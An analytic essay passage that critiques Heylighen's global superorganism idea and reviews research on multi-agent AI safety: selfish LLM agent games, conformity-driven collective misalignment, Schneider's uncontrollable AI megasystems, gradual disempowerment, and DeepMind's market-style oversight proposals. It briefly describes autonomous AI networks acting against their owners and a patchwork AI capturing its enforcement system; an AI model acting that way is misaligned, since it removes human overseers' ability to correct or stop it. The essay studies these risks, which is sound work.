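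Wilson agreed that no engineer could plan such a system from the top. But he insisted that "system-level adaptation requires system-level selection", and called the invisible hand "profoundly untrue" for systems that have not undergone such selection. Some primate societies are stable because bullies run them. He saw good examples of superorganisms among nations, firms and religions, but not yet at the global scale. Wilson is a sympathetic critic. According to CLEA's *human energy project*, both men sit on the scientific board of a project that promotes Teilhard's noosphere.

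Wilson's argument is stronger. Termites can get good results by following simple rules because selection among colonies has shaped those rules. Neighbours can adapt to each other in ways that leave both worse off, as in an arms race. Local adjustment also fails when the harm falls on people who cannot push back, and Heylighen conceded that it copes badly with global warming. Self-organisation needs no overall designer and works well where people gain by fitting in with one another, but even then it may need support. Heylighen suggests that markets disappointed after the fall of the Soviet Union because enforceable contracts and fair play were missing.

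Societies can also change through cultural evolution, which does not depend on genes. Heylighen finds selection between biological groups "rather unsatisfactory" as an explanation of human cooperation, because of free riders. He prefers to explain it by conformist pressure, which protects a norm of helping others within each group, and by competition between groups, which favours those with more helpful norms. This process needs no designer either, but it needs groups with different norms, so the global consensus on values and standards that Heylighen predicts would stop it.

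Countries and firms would still compete inside a world society and could copy each other's successes. But at the global level they are in the same position as the individuals in the example. A country that attracts business by cutting taxes and labour standards may prosper, and others may copy it because it prospers, while the world as a whole loses. Heylighen lists this kind of competition among the dangers of globalisation, together with international crime and money laundering, and says that only global control mechanisms can solve them.

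Institutions that punish free riding can increase cooperation without rival groups. Suppose an institution in the single group of 100 imposes a penalty worth 0.3 offspring on every free rider. Cooperators still leave 1.3 offspring each, but free riders now leave only 1.2, and the share of cooperators rises from 50% to 52%. It is harder to explain who would do the punishing, and for whose benefit. Heylighen cites a proposal by John Stewart in which a "manager", such as a ruler or a dominant subgroup, takes over a group in order to live off its output. A manager who tolerates free riding has a less productive group and loses out to other managers. This again relies on rivals, which a global manager would not have. It could stop everyone else from free riding and keep the proceeds.

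Policing can arise without a designer. Gardner and Grafen stress that it is a cause of group adaptation, not a result of it, and that honeybee workers may police one another to favour their own relatives, even against the colony's interest. States might likewise punish a polluter because the pollution harms them. But self-interest is unlikely to lead them to punish the strongest state or to restrain whoever does the punishing, so those tasks call for deliberate design.

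A single society can also test its own rules by trial and error. Heylighen described a kind of evolution in which "nothing gets killed". Belgium, for example, can replace a government that fails, and the country survives. By the end of the conversation he had rejected laissez-faire and called for top-down experiments. A government that wants more people vaccinated could try compulsion, privileges or easier access and see which works. This approach is close to Wilson's own position. It requires someone to decide what counts as success for the whole society, and it cannot correct a mistake that destroys the society.

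### Do people exist for society?

A society could be a healthy superorganism and still be a terrible place to live, because people do not exist for society as cells exist for the body. Nobody wrongs a skin cell by letting it die. Biology does little to ease this worry, because the good of the group, as Gardner and Grafen define it, is more surviving offspring. The colonies that best fit their theory are those in which most members never reproduce.

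Heylighen knows that comparing people to cells reminds readers of Hitler and Stalin. He answers that totalitarian states work differently from organisms. Soviet planners issued commands with little feedback about the results, and could not work out how many shoes people needed. He also argues that as organisations come to depend on one another, it becomes harder for any one of them to dominate.

Heylighen has a separate answer to the fear of a hive mind, in which everyone thinks alike. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby showed that a system needs a wide variety of responses to cope with a wide variety of disturbances. In Principia Cybernetica Web's FAQ, Heylighen applies this to ants, explaining that a colony whose members never left the existing trails would starve once the food there ran out. He adds that shared rules can increase freedom, as traffic rules do by letting people drive safely.

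These are good arguments against central planning and enforced conformity, but they justify freedom mainly by its usefulness. A society could get all the variety it needs while oppressing a small minority, or get it from machines. Dependence can also be one-sided. Heylighen himself expects global monopolies in some industries, such as computer operating systems, and a monopoly can lose any one customer more easily than that customer can do without the monopoly.

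The analogy is least helpful on the treatment of people who break the rules. Heylighen compares police and courts to an immune system, which puts criminals and terrorists in the place of cancer cells. But a court owes the accused a fair hearing, and an immune system has no such duty to a cancer cell. Heylighen's universal values, which he likens to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, protect people better than the analogy does and do not depend on it.

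### What remains without the analogy

At the end of *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen grants that a weaker theory of social evolution could explain most of the trends he describes, but says that only the organism model yields certain specific predictions. One was that crowded cities would have a network of tunnels, acting as society's circulatory system, that delivered goods automatically to the basement of every house. Nineteen years later, vans still deliver those goods. His prediction that the web would learn from its users has done better, but that prediction requires only an analogy between the web and a brain.

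In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Heylighen distinguishes three traditions behind the idea of a global brain. Organicism is the view that society or the planet is a living system, the aim of encyclopedism is a universal network of knowledge, and emergentism is the view that a higher level of mind will evolve. Only organicism depends on the analogy with an organism. A group can be more intelligent than its members even if they want different things. Market prices combine the knowledge of buyers and sellers whose interests are opposed, and scientists who compete for the same prize still build on each other's results.

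So a global brain could be highly intelligent without a common good to pursue. Rival states could use the same network to plan against each other, and linked AI services could cause harm that none of their designers intended. Heylighen acknowledges in his FAQ that people could use the global brain to learn how to cure their cancer or how to build a bomb.

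## Evidence from interacting AI systems: does distribution solve the control problem?

A network whose members have different goals can still be safe if people can correct it when it goes wrong. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people intend or value. The control problem is how to remain able to correct or stop a system more capable than its overseers. Researchers have mostly studied both for one system at a time. Spreading intelligence across many systems might avoid or delay these problems, or it might just move them from the individual machines to the network that connects them.

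### Safety in numbers

Bostrom gives a good argument for a world with many powers. He grants that a singleton makes all of civilisation depend on one system, without the protections of a divided world. If one state adopts a ruinous economic system, rivals may overtake it, other states may intervene, and some of its people may leave. Foreign inventions may eventually reach those who stay, and the example of happier countries may inspire them to reform or revolt. These protections disappear if a bad government rules everywhere. Such a government might also last for ever, if surveillance and mind control let it stop every challenge from within. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could deliberately preserve a variety of societies, but a bad one would have little reason to.

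These protections come from distributed control, not from distributed computation alone. People can only emigrate to a place that works differently. If everyone depends on the same network for work, money and news, they have nowhere else to go, however many computers the network contains. Heylighen's global brain, with its worldwide consensus on values, would therefore lose much of this protection. The separate communities that Veitas and Weinbaum imagine would keep more of it.

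Independent powers also create dangers that Bostrom thinks only a singleton may be able to remove. Besides arms races, he lists a race to colonise space that would use up the resources there, and a technological lead that lets one state or group take enormous wealth for itself. He argues that a singleton created beforehand could share the benefits more fairly. He also fears that competition could steer evolution towards a way of life that nobody wants. A singleton could prevent this by changing which traits help their bearers to spread.

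In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated harmful competition of this kind among AI assistants. They asked three language models to write strategies for games in which each player gains by leaving the work to others. They requested a selfish attitude in half the prompts and a collective one in the other half. The models then turned their strategies into 9,216 programs so that the researchers could run large groups with little computation.

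In one game, each player either keeps a point or puts it into a common pot, which the game doubles and divides equally. In a group of four, a contributor gets back 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 points, and so loses half a point. In a group of 64, a contributor gets back only 2 ÷ 64 ≈ 0.03 points, and loses almost the whole point.

The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with an assistant. After every round of games, each user compared results with another user chosen at random, and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if they had done better. The table shows the average welfare after 2,000 generations, where 0% is the worst possible total for the group and 100% is the best.

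| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying into a common pot | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster, which takes half the group | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a resource that regrows | 91% | 15% |

In the large groups, between 9% and 19% of users still had a collective attitude at the end. Willis and colleagues think selection between groups helped cooperation survive in two of the games with groups of four. Some small groups happened to contain only cooperators, who did so well that others copied them. A random group of 64 almost never contains only cooperators, and a planet-wide network has no rival groups.

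The assistants could not talk to or recognise one another or punish cheats, and the users had no loyalty to any product. The experiment therefore shows how badly competition can go without institutions, but not that only a singleton could supply them. Willis and colleagues recommend reputation systems, communication channels and limits on what agents may do.

### Time to correct mistakes

Distribution may at least give people more time to respond. A fast takeoff could be over before anyone reacts, but when a network grows over decades, many of its errors occur in public, where people can fix them one by one. The extra time helps only if someone is able to act. Bostrom observes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew directly out of world wars, so governments built these institutions only after the catastrophes.

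Cadell Last (2017), in *Global Commons in the Global Brain*, expected automation to disrupt work on a large scale by about 2025, and called for worldwide networks that people would manage democratically, outside both the state and the market. Although he criticizes Bostrom's centralism, he concedes, in a passage the P2P Foundation reproduces, that global institutions do not simply "happen". Connections between countries multiply by themselves because companies profit from them, whereas institutions require people to deliberate and decide. He leaves open how to build these institutions and what form they should take.

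Last's concession weakens the argument from delay, because people become more dependent on the network while they wait. A hospital that lets an AI system run its schedules can go back to the old method after a month, but after ten years nobody on the staff may remember it. Heylighen fears this decay of human abilities.

### Who controls a network that nobody designed?

In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) argues that large sets of interconnected AI services, which she calls AI megasystems, create a control problem of their own. Different companies, often competitors, build the parts and test their own products, but no one tests how all the products behave together. Schneider compares this to studying one bird to understand a flock. In her view, no single company or government has "the capacity or authority" to control a megasystem that spans many owners.

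Schneider expects people and megasystems to form one or more global brains within five to ten years, if they have not done so already. She calls a global brain "leashed in" if an organisation controls it, and autonomous if it sets its own goals and acts on them, perhaps against its owners' wishes. A leashed global brain still needs a trustworthy owner. Schneider points out that an authoritarian state would want tight control over its network and could use it to watch everyone. The owner can also lose control, because the parts may interact in ways the owner did not foresee.

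Identifying the system is also a problem. One app can serve several networks, each of which uses its data differently, and secret government systems may draw on all of them. Schneider calls this the network identification problem. The owner of a single dangerous machine at least knows which machine to unplug, but a regulator dealing with a network may not. Suppose that trading programs, news summaries and personal assistants together set off bank runs. Each company can show that its own product works as intended. If the regulator shuts down one product, the others may carry on without it, while shutting down all of them could stop people from paying for food.

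Schneider's experimental evidence is thin. Her main example is a game of hide-and-seek in which two teams of OpenAI's agents stockpiled objects to gain an advantage. But OpenAI had trained these agents to win the game. Their behaviour shows that agents can find unexpected ways to reach a given goal, but it doesn't show that separate services can merge into something with a goal of its own.

### How a group can settle on what its members lean against

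De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, provide better evidence that testing AI systems one at a time can miss a group effect. They gave 50 copies of a language model a choice between two opinions, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels. At each step, one copy saw the current opinions of all the others and named the opinion it wanted to support. The copies had no memory and exchanged no arguments. The researchers studied nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, and one formula fitted almost all the results:

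P = ½ × [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

P is the chance that a copy picks the first opinion, and m is the share of the group that holds the first opinion minus the share that holds the second. The variable h is the model's own leaning, and β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. Tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1.

Suppose h is 0.1 and β is 2. In an evenly divided group, a copy picks the first opinion about 60% of the time, so the group drifts towards it. But if 45 of the 50 copies start with the second opinion, m is −0.8 and the chance drops to about 6%. The group then settles with about 48 copies holding the second opinion, even though the model leans towards the first. When β is 2, this can happen if h is below about 0.27. If h is higher, the group moves to the first opinion from any starting point.

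In one test, the researchers asked copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B to choose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly divided settled on self-identification, but when 45 of the 50 copies started with biological sex classification, almost every group stayed with it. On energy, groups of the same model always returned to renewables, however many copies started out supporting fossil fuels. According to the formula, groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma, about 60% with a small Gemini model and about 30% with a small GPT-5 model.

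These results count against Heylighen's hope that conformist pressure will hold a cooperative society together. Conformity protects whichever opinion starts well ahead, good or bad. Slow change does not help much once a group is stuck, because its members keep confirming one another's choice.

De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it departs from the opinion it would have reached from an even split. This is a much weaker condition than conflict with human values, and some of the opinion pairs were harmless, such as cats versus dogs. The copies also saw only a list of opinions, and the researchers switched off or minimized step-by-step reasoning. An agent that could check the facts might resist a mistaken majority.

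An earlier experiment by Ashery and colleagues found a group preference even where individual agents had none. Random pairs of agents each chose a word and received a reward if the words matched or a penalty if they did not. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models might be repeating what they had read about this well-known game. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the strength and direction of the group preference vary between models, which is hard to explain by memorised text alone. The dispute matters less for safety than for psychology, since a group that copies a bad outcome from its training data still produces a bad outcome.

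Laboratory groups are a poor model of a worldwide network in other ways. Such a network mixes different AI models with people, firms and laws, and most of its members see only a few of the others. This variety could break up a mistaken consensus, or let several survive in different places. There may also be less variety than there seems to be if many services run on the same few models. De Marzo and colleagues could restart a group 25 times from the same position to see how often it went wrong, but nobody can restart a worldwide network that way.

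### Will people still have a say?

People can belong to a network without controlling it. This weakens a reply open to global brain theorists, that people are part of the network and will keep it on course. In Schneider's account, social media users already belong to a network, since they supply it with data and it shapes what they see. Yet many of them cannot stop the platforms from showing them alarming posts.

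*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how people could lose their influence without any AI seizing power. People steer economies and states deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because these systems need their work. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' wages has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If it could be funded by taxes on AI companies instead, it would have much less reason to do so. Firms that keep people in charge of decisions may also lose business to firms that let faster machines decide.

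The same change would weaken people's influence over the market, which Heylighen relies on to serve consumers. Most consumers have money because they work. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70% of the US economy. If the economy grew tenfold while consumer spending only doubled, people could buy twice as much as before, but their spending would fall from 70% to 14% of the economy. The market would then respond mostly to demand from sources other than consumers.

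*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help where people outperformed the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. If that pattern persists, better AI will give employers more reasons to remove people.

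The AI systems in those experiments are now old, and newer evidence is mixed. Most of Google's code changes still needed a human in 2026, but Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needed only one researcher to direct the agents. Average performance is also the wrong measure for a safety check, because a person who slows the work down may be worth keeping to catch one disastrous order. A firm under pressure from faster rivals may disagree.

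Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like Kulveit's describe how each loss of influence leads to the next, but not how people notice, organise and resist. Beliefs about AI can change society before the technology does, much as a rumour can bankrupt a sound bank by making its customers withdraw their money. Jedlička therefore expects conflict and sudden reversals instead of a smooth decline.

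Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they argue that companies will use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, and that workers will lose leverage once machines can replace them. Both sides may be right at different times. A strike can still stop a port that needs dockworkers, but it has little force after the port has automated. If Jedlička is right, people are less likely to lose power quietly, but the outcome still isn't safe, because the conflicts he predicts could themselves do great damage.

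### Remedies, and who would run them

Heylighen predicted a "computer immune system" in 2007, before he proposed the "global immune system". An immune system looks for invaders or for cells that have gone wrong. De Marzo's experiments contained no equivalent of either, because each of the 50 copies would have shown its usual leaning if tested alone. A defence against this sort of failure has to monitor how the members affect one another.

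In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose such a defence. They take seriously the possibility that human-level AI will first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents. One agent might find a company's accounts, another extract the figures and a third calculate the trends, together producing an analysis that none could produce alone. They want such agents to trade in a controlled market with gates between it and the outside world. Every agent would have to meet minimum safety standards, human and automated overseers would monitor the market, and laws would determine who pays for harm.

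Several of their measures address problems described above. Each agent would have an unforgeable identity tied to a legal owner. It would pay a deposit before taking on risky work, and lose the money if it behaved maliciously or negligently. Agents would also pay a fee for burdening others, for example by filling a shared database with near-duplicates. These fees should discourage some of the selfish behaviour in Willis's games. Overseers would search for clusters of agents that were forming an "intelligence core", which would help with Schneider's identification problem, at least for agents inside the market.

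Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network could be easier to govern than a single powerful AI, because overseers can record messages and payments more easily than they can read a machine's reasoning. This is an advantage if the dangerous agents join the market. However, safety checks take time and money, so unchecked agents may be cheaper. They hope that customers will pay more for certified agents. They also propose circuit breakers, which slow or stop trading when activity spikes. These could interrupt a financial panic, but they would probably miss a group of agents that settled on a wrong answer without a spike in activity. Many of these measures are still only proposals.

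Someone would also have to run the identity register, judge the agents and order a halt. Tomašev and colleagues accept that this requires some central enforcement. They warn that powerful people, or the patchwork AI itself, could capture the enforcement system and use it as a weapon. This brings back Bostrom's worry about keeping all the eggs in one basket. Their safeguards include several independent overseers, limits on how much computing power any group may hold, and international agreements that leave no safe havens.

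Independent overseers protect well against a corrupt official or a careless company, but they can do much less about a powerful government that wants its own agents to keep running. An authority strong enough to overrule every government would come close to a singleton. Without such an authority, each state could still police the data centres on its territory, and treaties could commit it to doing so. That might work well against fraud and accidents, which most governments want to stop. It would be weakest in an arms race, where each government fears that its rivals will leave their systems switched on.
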